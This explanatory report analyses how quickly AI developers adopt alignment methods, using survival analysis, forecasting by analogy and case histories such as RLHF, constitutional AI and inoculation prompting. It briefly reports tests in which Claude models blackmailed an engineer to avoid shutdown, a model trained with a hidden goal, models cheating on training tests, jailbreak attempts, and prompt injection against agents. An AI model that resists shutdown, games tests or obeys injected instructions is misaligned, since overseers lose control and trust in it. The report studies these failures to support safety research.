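The number of methods waiting falls from seven to five between years 2 and 4, because developers adopted one method at year 2 and the record for another ends at year 3. The method whose record ends at year 3 counts in the first two rows, when it was known to be unused, and then drops out. The method whose record ends at year 5 also drops out once its record ends.

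The estimated median lag is 7 years, which is when the share of methods still unadopted first falls to half or less. The four adopted methods alone gave a median of 3 years, and counting the censored methods as adopted on the day the record ended would give 4.5 years. Both estimates are too short.

This also changes the funder's decision, because the estimated chance that developers adopt a method within 24 months is now 25%, half the estimate from the adopted cases.

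After year 7 the estimate stays at 40%, because the two remaining methods were still unused when their records ended at years 8 and 10. The average lag therefore can't be calculated from these data. If developers had adopted every remaining method in year 10, the average would be about 6.4 years, so 6.4 years is only a minimum.

With only eight cases, all these numbers are very uncertain. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 80% for the share still unadopted after seven years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate handles unfinished cases correctly, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from such a small sample.

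### When the missing outcomes are not random

The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the lag. In a medical study, patients who drop out must have the same future risk as similar patients who stay, as *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains. If the sickest patients tend to leave, the survival estimate will be too high.

With alignment methods, this assumption could fail in at least three ways. If a researcher stopped checking on methods that seemed unlikely to be adopted, the estimated lag would be too short, because those methods would be given the same chance of later adoption as methods that developers are still considering. If a company stopped publishing its training procedures just as it began to use more alignment methods, the estimated lag would be too long. It would also be too long if developers have recently become faster at adopting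 methods, because the methods with the shortest records are mostly the newest, and their later years would be estimated from older methods that were adopted more slowly.

A forecaster can check how much the missing outcomes matter by assuming the extremes. In the example, the records for two of the eight methods end before year 7. If developers adopted both right after their records ended, 25% of the methods would remain unadopted after seven years. If developers never adopted either, 50% would. Reporting these limits alongside the 40% estimate would show readers how much it depends on the missing outcomes.

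### Whether and when

The standard approach to this kind of data assumes that every case would reach the event if researchers waited long enough. That is true when the event is death, but some technologies are never adopted. Some released prisoners also never return to prison, so researchers who study them have used models that divide people into those who will eventually return and those who never will.

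For technologies, let a be the chance that developers ever adopt a method, and let w(t) be the share of eventually adopted methods that are still waiting after t years. Then

share unadopted after t years = (1 − a) + a × w(t)

In the example, the share unadopted levels off at 40%. If the forecaster treats that share as permanent, a is 60%. Among the methods that developers eventually adopt, 58% are still unadopted after two years and 33% after four, so their median lag is 4 years. The 60% chance of adoption and the 4-year median lag for adopted methods replace the single estimate of 7 years.

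But the same data are consistent with developers eventually adopting everything. Developers adopted four of the eight methods over a combined 40 years of waiting, or 0.1 adoptions per year of waiting. At that constant rate, 50% of methods would still be unadopted after 7 years and 37% after 10, not far from the Kaplan–Meier figures. But after 20 years, only 14% would be unadopted, compared with 40% in the model where some methods never succeed. Forecasters would need much longer records to tell which model is better. Until then, they have to judge the chance that a method is ever adopted, and state that it is a judgment.

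Estimating the two numbers separately is still useful because they can have different causes. A developer might reject a method permanently because it makes the model worse at paid work, or accept it but wait for the next training run. Knowing how long training runs last would help predict the length of that wait, but not whether the developer will reject the method.

Internet standards provide some evidence on what predicts whether a technology is adopted at all. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin and colleagues (2021) used an earlier dataset in which experts had labelled 251 standards from 1983 to 2011 as successfully deployed or not. They tried to predict these labels from features of the standards, their authors and the email discussions about them. Given one deployed and one undeployed standard, their statistical model ranked the deployed one higher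 about 82% of the time, compared with 65% for a simpler model. The comparison is imperfect because the better model covered only the 155 standards with complete data.

Deployment was more likely when a standard replaced an earlier one or when other standards cited it within a year. A standard's security benefits had no statistically significant effect, which gives a little reason to doubt that safety alone will persuade companies to adopt an alignment method. Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015), in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, found that compatibility with older systems was key for extensions and new versions of existing protocols but not for entirely new ones. Adoption may likewise depend on different factors for an alignment method that modifies an existing training procedure than for one that replaces it. These models predict whether people will use a standard, so a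 forecaster would need to estimate separately how long adoption will take.

### What a handful of cases can support

With very few cases, a simple rule shows how often to expect a surprise. Suppose a forecaster has n comparable cases with completely known lags. If nothing distinguishes the next case from them in advance, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to have the longest lag. The chance that the next one takes longer than all the others is therefore

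1 ÷ (n + 1)

The chance that it is faster than all of them is the same.

The air brake and seat belt lags compared earlier were 8, 9 and 13 years. Under this rule, the next comparable technology has a 25% chance of taking more than 13 years, a 25% chance of taking less than 8, and a 50% chance of falling in between. A forecaster needs 19 past cases before the rule gives only a 5% chance that the next lag will exceed them all.

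The rule doesn't apply directly to the eight invented methods, because four of their lags are unknown. If the list contains only adopted technologies, the rule gives the chance that the next adopted technology will have a long lag, and leaves out the chance that a technology is never adopted. The rule also assumes that the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. A forecaster who doubts that a language model resembles a railway should allow more than a 25% chance that the lag will be shorter than any in the list, and more than a 25% chance that it will be longer.

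### How accurate forecasts by analogy have been

Companies regularly forecast sales of products they have not launched yet, so marketing researchers have been able to test whether past cases help. These forecasts are generally poor. In a survey summarized in O'Reilly's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, firms reported an average accuracy of 58% one year after launch. Accuracy was 72% for cheaper versions of existing products but 40% for products that were new to the world.

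Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, ran one of the larger tests. They took 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, and used them to forecast annual sales of 21 later products, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They used the Bass model, a common description of how products spread:

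new buyers per year = p(m − Y) + q(Y ÷ m)(m − Y)

Here Y is the number of people who have already bought the product and m is the number who eventually will. The parameter p reflects how readily people buy on their own, and q reflects how much earlier buyers influence them. The researchers estimated p and q for each old product and applied them to the new ones in several ways. They measured each forecast's average error as a percentage of the product's mean annual sales.

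| Past products used for the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Best single product, chosen in hindsight | 30% |
| All 23 products | 53% |
| Five most similar products | 53% |
| Three most similar products | 59% |
| Most similar product | 65% |
| One product chosen at random | 69% |

Even a forecaster who knew which old product would work best would have been wrong by 30% on average. The errors also varied widely between products. Forecasts based on all 23 old products had an average error of 12% for cable television receivers and 116% for personal video recorders. These figures probably understate the method's error, because they rely on a final market size m estimated from sales data that a real forecaster wouldn't have.

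Using several cases clearly helped, but using more than five or six added little. Choosing the most similar product did not work significantly better than choosing one at random, even though the researchers had compared products on 13 characteristics, including price and portability. The seven-question table used earlier to compare air brakes and seat belts with an alignment method may not identify the most useful cases either. Lovallo and colleagues had more success weighting past films by similarity, but moviegoers may be better at judging what makes films alike than researchers are at judging what makes electronics spread.

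Part of the error arose because q, the influence of earlier buyers, was higher for the newer products, even after the researchers allowed for those products' shorter sales histories. Forecasts from older products therefore tended to underestimate q, and averaging more of the older products could not correct this.

Other tests have been more favourable. *Forecasting new product life cycle curves* (2019) describes a method that groups past products with similar sales patterns. In a test on Dell products, its errors were about 2–3% lower than those of the company's own forecasts. The improvement is modest, but it was over the forecasts of a firm that launches many similar products.

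Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, got better results by combining past cases with early data on the new product. They studied 12 launches, including biscuits, spreads and prescription drugs, and calculated what share of each product's first-year triers had tried it by a given week. The average was 31% by week 13, so a manager could estimate the first-year total by multiplying the number at week 13 by about three.

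They then tested the method on 34 other drug launches, measuring how many doctors had prescribed each drug. With 13 weeks of data, its estimate of the year-end total was off by 26% on average, compared with 28% for the best standard model and 41% for a straight line. Its error in predicting the path during the rest of the year was 12%, compared with 20% for the standard model.

Standard models that included a group of people who would never try the product did no better than those without one. Whether someone is a late buyer or will never buy may matter little over a single year, but it matters much more over the decades that some safety technologies take to spread.

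In the original 12 launches, the year-end error fell from 84% with four weeks of data to 57% with eight and 13% with thirteen. A forecaster who estimates an adoption lag on the day researchers show that an alignment method works has no such data. Goodwin and colleagues warn in their review that, for radical innovations, the chance of finding a past product with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable. They also note that sales forecasters rarely give probability ranges, so there is little evidence on whether forecasters know how wrong they are likely to be. The first forecast for an alignment method should therefore have a wide range, which the forecaster can narrow once one or two developers have started using the method.

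## How quickly AI developers have taken up alignment methods

The alignment methods that AI developers have already adopted are the closest reference class for a new one. This class is small, but unlike brakes and seat belts, its cases involve the same few companies and the same kind of product as a new method would, with no old equipment to replace. Each lag below runs from the first public evidence that a method works in a language model to a company's release of a model that it trained, tested or guarded with the method.

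### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of short clips of a model playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot, and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the researchers trained the first model to score well with it. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to language in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Readers preferred the resulting summaries to those of much larger models that had only imitated human examples.

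OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow instructions, the default for its business customers in January 2022. *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-stage procedure behind it as having become the industry standard. Developers first train a model on human demonstrations, then build a reward model from human rankings, then use reinforcement learning to raise the first model's score from the reward model. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The method therefore improved the product considerably, which gave developers a reason besides safety to adopt it.

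The date of first use depends on how much of the procedure a model must use to count. According to an index of models that OpenAI later published for researchers, the InstructGPT models on sale in January 2022 were trained only to imitate answers that people rated highly. The first one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model came out on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT. The lag for the complete method is therefore 65 months from the 2017 paper, or 27 months from the 2020 paper. If imitating highly rated answers counts as first use, the lag from the 2020 paper is 17 months.

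The 27-month figure fits the earlier rule that the lag starts when the method has been shown to work. In 2017 the method worked in games and simulations, and nobody was selling a chatbot that could use it.

Anthropic released Claude, also trained on human preferences, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Anthropic was hardly an independent second adopter, because its founders include Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper at OpenAI. Meta followed with Llama 2 in July 2023, and Google's report on its Gemini models described the same procedure that December. All four big developers that Lu and colleagues name were therefore using the method within 39 months of the 2020 paper.

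### Adoption within months

Later methods reached products much faster. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a model's judgments replace human ratings of harmfulness. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and released Claude, trained with it, three months later. Google became the second developer 12 months after the paper, when its December 2023 report on Gemini described a method loosely inspired by constitutional AI, with Google's own content policies as the principles. Under a looser definition of the method, the second developer would be OpenAI, with no lag behind Anthropic, because GPT-4 was released on the same day as Claude and had also learned partly from a model that graded its answers against written rules.

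Researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimization in May 2023. It trains a model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, and Lu and colleagues credit it with making training more stable and efficient. The French developer Mistral used it about six months later, in a model released that December, and Meta used it in Llama 3 in April 2024, 11 months after its introduction. A forecaster who considers Mistral too small to be a frontier developer would take Meta's 11 months as the lag to first use by a frontier developer.

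Constitutional classifiers are filters that screen what users ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. In tests published in January 2025, they cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Software makers rarely accept a protection that slows programs by more than 10%, yet Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, less than four months after the tests were published.

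Anthropic's safety policy probably explains the speed. It called for stronger safeguards once a model might substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the company could not rule that out for Opus 4. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a two-stage monitor for dangerous biology. OpenAI may count as the second adopter, depending on whether the definition requires filters trained on examples generated from written rules.

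Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using interpretability tools among other methods. Anthropic first included such tools in its pre-release tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, six and a half months after the paper. The lag is two years if measured from October 2023, when Anthropic published readable features extracted from a small model. But finding readable features doesn't show that they help an auditor catch a misbehaving model.

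Inoculation prompting may be the alignment method that developers have taken up fastest. When training data contains bad behaviour, such as code that cheats on its tests, the developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that explicitly asks for that behaviour. Because the instruction already prompts the cheating, training does less to make it a habit, and the model cheats less when the instruction is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) reported that this worked in four settings without much loss of useful skills. The paper tested the method only on models that learn by imitating examples. In some cases, the method also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

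On November 21, 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of cheating during reinforcement learning and said it was already using inoculation prompting to train Claude. Measured to that statement, the lag is about a month at most, and it could be zero if Anthropic started before October. The method takes almost no effort to try, since it changes only the wording of training prompts.

### Methods in use before publication

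Some companies publish a method that is already in their products. OpenAI described deliberative alignment on December 20, 2024. The method teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI had already used the method on its o1 model, which came out on December 5.

Anthropic waited longer to publish its work on teaching models the reasons for their principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 8, 2026) reports that the company had applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That model came out in November 2025, so Anthropic was using the techniques more than five months before it published them.

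The research began after tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar scenarios cut the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers included discussion of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data worked as well as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. Separately, training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

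Anthropic also dropped one method, training on scenarios that resemble the blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models it trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterward, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic moved to the newer techniques within two months of releasing Sonnet 4.5. A forecaster who recorded only first use would have counted the older method as a success.

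Filtering dangerous material out of training data also reached a product before outsiders published the main evidence for it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., August 2025), a study by the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, found that small models trained without text about dangerous biology resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. OpenAI had been filtering such material since at least GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier, in May 2024.

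Filters and classifiers mainly prevent misuse and do little to shape a model's goals, so a strict definition of alignment methods would leave them out. They are still useful comparisons, since the same companies decide whether to accept their drawbacks.

These cases need a separate group because their lag depends partly on when the company chose to publish. If a funder has a working method that was developed outside the company, its adoption lag can't be below zero. Averaging these cases with the others would make adoption look faster than it is for anyone who has to persuade a developer to use a method.

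### Did Anthropic influence OpenAI?

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also said it was exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and would share results later. If Anthropic's work prompted this, it would be a rare visible case of one frontier developer adopting another's alignment method.

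The timing is consistent with OpenAI having followed Anthropic. In January, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that explains the reasons behind the company's intentions and plays a central part in training. Kutasov and colleagues added experiments in May and hoped that other frontier developers could apply similar techniques. OpenAI's statement came less than six months later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), remarked that the update echoes Anthropic's approach but offered no evidence that one led to the other.

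OpenAI could also have arrived at the idea on its own. Its deliberative alignment method was already teaching models the company's written rules in 2024. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the basic problem of alignment as generalization, meaning that models can fail to carry the values they learned in training into new situations (quoted in Reece 2026, *Alignment and distrust*). Someone who sees the problem this way could decide to teach values more deeply without reading anything by Anthropic.

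The two companies' documents haven't converged much either. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. OpenAI's document still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz judged that "if anything the contrast widened". A company copying its rival's approach would probably have moved closer to it.

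Both explanations could be true. OpenAI's researchers very likely read Anthropic's results, and those results may have made an existing idea seem more promising. The technical results OpenAI has promised could help settle the question if they cite Anthropic's experiments or use similar data.

The answer doesn't affect the forecast question proposed earlier, because OpenAI wouldn't count as an adopter yet either way. It is still exploring such training and concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the new document. But influence matters to people who fund alignment research, because publishing a method may do little to speed up its adoption elsewhere if developers reach the same methods independently.

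### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped the judge could spot a false argument when an equally capable opponent pointed out the flaw, even if the judge could not have answered the question alone. Seven years later, in May 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute were still outlining what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep a model safe. No frontier developer had by then announced a product trained with debate.

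Counting from 2018 gives a lag of at least 84 months, but the evidence that debate works in language models is much newer. In February 2024, Khan and colleagues tested it on questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Counting from then, the record to May 2025 covers only 15 months. The air brake's lag, discussed earlier, similarly depends on whether we count from the first version or the improved one.

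Developers may also not have needed debate yet. It is meant for supervising models whose work people can no longer judge directly, and until recently people could judge most of what models produced. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan included debate among the ideas the company was researching for this purpose. If nobody has adopted a method because D, in the condition R + L < D, is still far off, a forecaster can learn little from that about how long adoption would take once the method became urgent.

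### The lags compared

The table gives each lag to the nearest month. "Inside" means that the method's inventors worked at the first company to use it or, for debate, at the company most likely to use it.

| Method | First public evidence | First use | Months to first use | Months to second developer | Inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | September 2020 | OpenAI, November 2022 | 27 | 30 | Inside |
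| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic, March 2023 | 3 | 12 | Inside |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | Mistral, December 2023 | 6 | 11 | Outside |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 4 | Unclear | Inside |
| Interpretability in pre-release tests | March 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | 7 | – | Inside |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Anthropic, by November 2025 | About 1 | – | Mixed |
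| Debate | February 2024 | None by May 2025 | More than 15 | – | Inside |

A dash means only that the table gives no date. Another developer may have used the method without announcing it.

The median lag to first use is 6 months, with debate treated as a censored case. That is shorter than the nine years carmakers took to make automatic braking standard on half of their new models, or the four years Google took to put control-flow integrity into Android once a practical version existed. Five of the six adopted methods would have met the earlier funder's 24-month limit.

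The median is sensitive to which methods are on the list. Adding deliberative alignment, teaching reasons and data filtering, each with a lag of zero, cuts it to 3 months. If six more proposals that developers had left unused for over 27 months were added, fewer than half of the methods would have been adopted by the end of the record, and there would be no median. Finding six such proposals in the alignment literature would probably not be hard.

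Besides coming from the same industry, most of the methods that were adopted quickly had practical benefits or cost very little. Learning from preferences made models more useful, direct preference optimization made training simpler, and inoculation prompting was nearly free. Constitutional classifiers are the clearest exception, since they cost money and sometimes block harmless requests, and Anthropic adopted them under a policy it had already announced. The table has no close match for a new method that costs as much and isn't supported by an existing policy.

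In the three cases where both adoption dates are known, the second developer adopted the method three to nine months after the first. These are the three oldest methods and may also be the three most commercially useful, so they are weak evidence of how soon a second company would adopt a method that only makes its models safer.

### Inside and outside inventors

Direct preference optimization is the only adopted method in the table that came entirely from outside AI companies, even though universities publish plenty of research on AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities wrote 795 of them, about two-thirds.

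Quality or relevance may be part of the explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The study also covers subjects such as bias, which only the academic researchers in the sample now study, so many of the university papers don't propose anything a developer could use in a training run.

Adoption also depends on access to training data. A researcher inside a company can test a method on the next model's training data. Outsiders usually can't see that data, so they have to show that a method works on a smaller public model and hope the result carries over. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even other developers may find that details of Anthropic's training system matter in undocumented ways.

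Some inventions are hard to assign to either group. The team behind the October 2025 paper on inoculation prompting included Anthropic fellows, Anthropic employees and a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. A second team studied the technique at the same time and named it. Outside researchers may be able to shorten the adoption lag by working with a developer's staff, although one case can't show that this works.

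The lags give no sign that developers adopt outside methods more slowly than inside ones. Developers took 6 months to adopt direct preference optimization, an outside method, which is in the middle of the range for inside methods. The larger disadvantage of outside methods may be a lower chance of being adopted at all. The earlier analysis treated this chance separately from the waiting time. Estimating it would require a list of outside methods that someone drew up before knowing which ones developers would use.

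### User controls in AI agents

A study of AI agents did include unused methods. Agents are systems that take actions such as running commands, editing files and browsing the web. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, so researchers have proposed many ways to keep agents doing what their users want. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) sorted these proposals into five kinds and checked which of them 21 agent products offered as of April 2026.

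| Kind of control | What happens | Academic papers | Products, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user sets which files and services the agent may reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The user approves individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks which sources of data the agent may trust | 8 | 0 |
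| Intent anchoring | Software checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that industry has rejected the methods academics prefer, but the evidence only partly supports this. None of these products used trust labelling or intent anchoring, the subjects of 13 papers. However, another 13 papers were about policy specification, which two-thirds of the products had, so the two unused methods were not clearly the ones academics studied most.

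The unused methods are also new. Several of the papers that Wang and colleagues cite for them date from October 2024 to June 2025, so developers had had only 10 to 18 months to respond. Learning from human preferences would also have looked like a failure at that age. The study shows that developers did not adopt these methods quickly, but it does not show that they have rejected them.

Wang and colleagues see the pattern as evidence that people judge an agent's actions more reliably than another model does. They point out that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. Developers may also rely on user approval because it is easy to build and leaves the work to users, though users who face dozens of requests for a single task may stop reading them. None of the 21 products had adopted the approach of an academic system that asks for approval only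 when an action looks risky, even though that system stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments with only a 2% loss of usefulness.

Developers may have adopted weaker controls than those in the research, just as a weaker version of automatic braking spread first. Academic work on policy specification often uses formal rules that a computer can enforce exactly. Many products instead let users write rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent to obey them, so an attack that misleads the agent can also defeat the rules.

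This evidence is only partly relevant to training methods. Many of the 21 products come from companies that build on other developers' models, and users have to operate these controls themselves. Wang and colleagues also relied on public documents, so they could not have counted any undisclosed checks that companies run on their agents' actions.

### Written safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. METR has tracked the later ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its first edition, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one:

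- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI
- NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42

Twelve companies published frameworks within 27 months, which is fast for a safety technology. A public promise seems to have helped. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Assuming that all twelve publishers were among these 20, half of the group had published by some point between 3 and 19 months after the summit. Outsiders could easily see who had kept the promise, as they could with carmakers' promise to fit automatic brakes.

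Publishing a framework requires much less of a company than changing how it trains a model. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight give conditions for halting development. Three, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control by name among the main threats they cover. Counting only frameworks with conditions for halting development would lower the adoption rate among the 20 companies from 60% to 40%.

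Laws may soon make the number of published frameworks less informative. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so later publications will partly reflect a legal requirement.

A second kind of document, setting out how a model should behave, is now spreading in a similar way. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023, OpenAI published its first Model Spec a year later, and Microsoft issued its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). By November 2026, frontier developers from around the world had begun to publish such documents, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). These documents also describe intentions, so a developer can publish one long before its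 models follow it.

### Secrecy and the small sample

Strauss and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly keep research findings internal and that outsiders can't see the data companies use to adjust their models. This affects measured adoption lags in two opposite ways.

Adoption lags look longer than they are when a company uses a method without disclosing it. Outsiders had no full account of how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 until May 2026. Earlier that year, *Alignment Pretraining* had proposed adding synthetic text to a model's training data, text that closely resembles the documents and stories Anthropic was already using. An outsider checking in February 2026 might have wrongly concluded that no developer had adopted such a method. Undisclosed use could also hide second adopters of most of the methods in the table.

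But secrecy also hides methods that companies tried and rejected. A company has more reason to describe a technique that improved its product than to announce that a published method failed in its tests. The visible cases are therefore mostly successes, which makes the chance of adoption look higher than it is. Forecasters can't tell from public documents which error is larger.

The sample also depends heavily on one company. Anthropic was the first user in four of the six adopted cases, perhaps because it adopts methods quickly, publishes more about its training and testing, or both. If lags within one company have a correlation of 0.5, those four cases provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, by the formula for correlated cases. All six then provide as much as three to four independent cases.

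Even if all six were independent, the next adopted method would have a one in seven chance of taking longer than 27 months. A forecaster should put the chance higher for a method that comes from outside, costs a lot to run or has to be adopted by a company other than Anthropic, because the table has at most two cases of each kind.

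## Adjusting for the speed of AI development

Carmakers bring out new models once a year, while some AI developers do so every few months. An adoption lag measured for car safety technology may therefore be too long for AI. How much a forecaster should shorten it depends on which unit of time, such as a year or the interval between models, they expect to carry over from one industry to the other.

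### Three clocks

Calendar years are a sensible unit for measuring adoption lags if budgets, habits and laws cause the delay, since these don't necessarily change any faster in AI. If a company can add a safety measure only when it launches a product, the better unit is the product generation. If the company is waiting for evidence, the better unit is the research cycle, the time it takes to try an idea and see the result.

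After HLDI's 2011 study of Volvo's automatic emergency braking, carmakers took about nine years to make the technology standard on half of their new model lines.

If we count each model year as one product generation, the lag is nine generations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, an average of three months apart. By August 2026 its models also included Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so the pace had probably not slowed. At three-month intervals, nine generations would take 27 months.

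Time can also be measured in research cycles. HLDI published its first study of a collision-avoidance system in 2009 and the Volvo study two years later. If a cycle lasts two years, nine years contain 4.5 cycles. AI research can move much faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that an AI agent tested more than 50 ways of aligning a model in about 60 hours. If that counts as one cycle, 4.5 cycles take about 11 days.

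| Clock | Lag in cars | Length of one unit in AI | Converted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 9 years | 1 year | 108 months |
| Product generations | 9 model years | 3 months | 27 months |
| Research cycles | 4.5 cycles | 60 hours | 11 days |

The longest answer is almost 300 times as long as the shortest. The answers also depend on how each unit is defined. If a generation means a full redesign, and a carmaker redesigns a car every six years, the lag is 1.5 generations, or 4.5 months in AI. If a research cycle means a careful six-month study by people, the third answer rises from 11 days to 27 months.

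Developers' adoption record provides a rough check on these conversions. For the three alignment methods with a known second adopter, the second company started using the method 11, 12 and 30 months after the first public evidence. Two adopters are half of the four big developers, so these lags are roughly comparable to the braking figure. The 27-month conversion falls within their range, while 108 months and 11 days are far outside it. But three methods are too few to establish that product generations are the right unit for converting adoption lags, and the 4.5-month version falls outside the range.

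It is more reliable to split the lag into parts and convert each part separately, because different things cause the delay in each.

### Replacing old models

Replacement time is almost zero when a model runs on its developer's own computers. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A carmaker could not withdraw cars already on the road this way. Replacing a model with a safer one takes longer than withdrawing it, because the developer first needs a replacement that customers will accept.

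Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run the models, so they can't add an alignment method to copies people have already downloaded or switch those copies off. There seems to be little data on how long people keep using them. Chen and colleagues were still experimenting in 2026 on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, both from 2024, but they chose models that still misbehaved enough to leave room for improvement, so their choice is weak evidence of what ordinary users do.

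A small share of old copies can delay the last stage of adoption for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI use runs on developers' own computers and switches to a safer model at once. The other 20% runs on downloaded copies, and people retire 30% of the remaining copies each year. Adoption reaches 80% immediately but takes almost four years to reach 95%. Old cars slow the spread of new safety features in the same way.

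The forecast question proposed earlier counts companies that release a model with the method, so replacement time doesn't affect its answer. Someone who worries about criminals using old open-weight models would need a separate question about the copies in use.

### Deciding to use a method

More frequent releases shorten only the part of decision time that a company spends waiting for its next release. Suppose a developer needs ten months to examine the evidence, accept the cost and assign staff. If it releases one model a year and finishes these steps at a random point in the release cycle, it waits another six months on average, for a total of 16 months. With a release every three months, the average wait is 1.5 months and the total is 11.5 months, only 28% less.

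Faster releases don't make a method cheaper to use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents customers, capability research and safety research as competing for the same chips. It cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position can sell about 17% fewer answers if it uses a method that adds 20% to the computation behind each one.

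Customers might be willing to pay for some of this. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found only weak price sensitivity among businesses that build on Claude, and they tended to use it most for the more expensive tasks. That suggests a developer could raise its prices somewhat to cover the cost of a safety method. But these businesses were paying for models that did their tasks well, and they may be less willing to pay for protection from harms that mostly fall on other people.

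Staff at AI developers also have limited time, as did staff at many of the websites that were slow to adopt encryption. A developer that launches a model every three months may have even less time to consider a method nobody is demanding, because the same people have more launches to prepare.

Competition gives companies a reason to adopt methods that improve their products and to avoid methods that delay releases. The first effect probably sped up the adoption of direct preference optimization. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. An extra two months of safety work would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The group thinks the US could tolerate more delay than this suggests, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and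 methods. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

### Testing for rare failures

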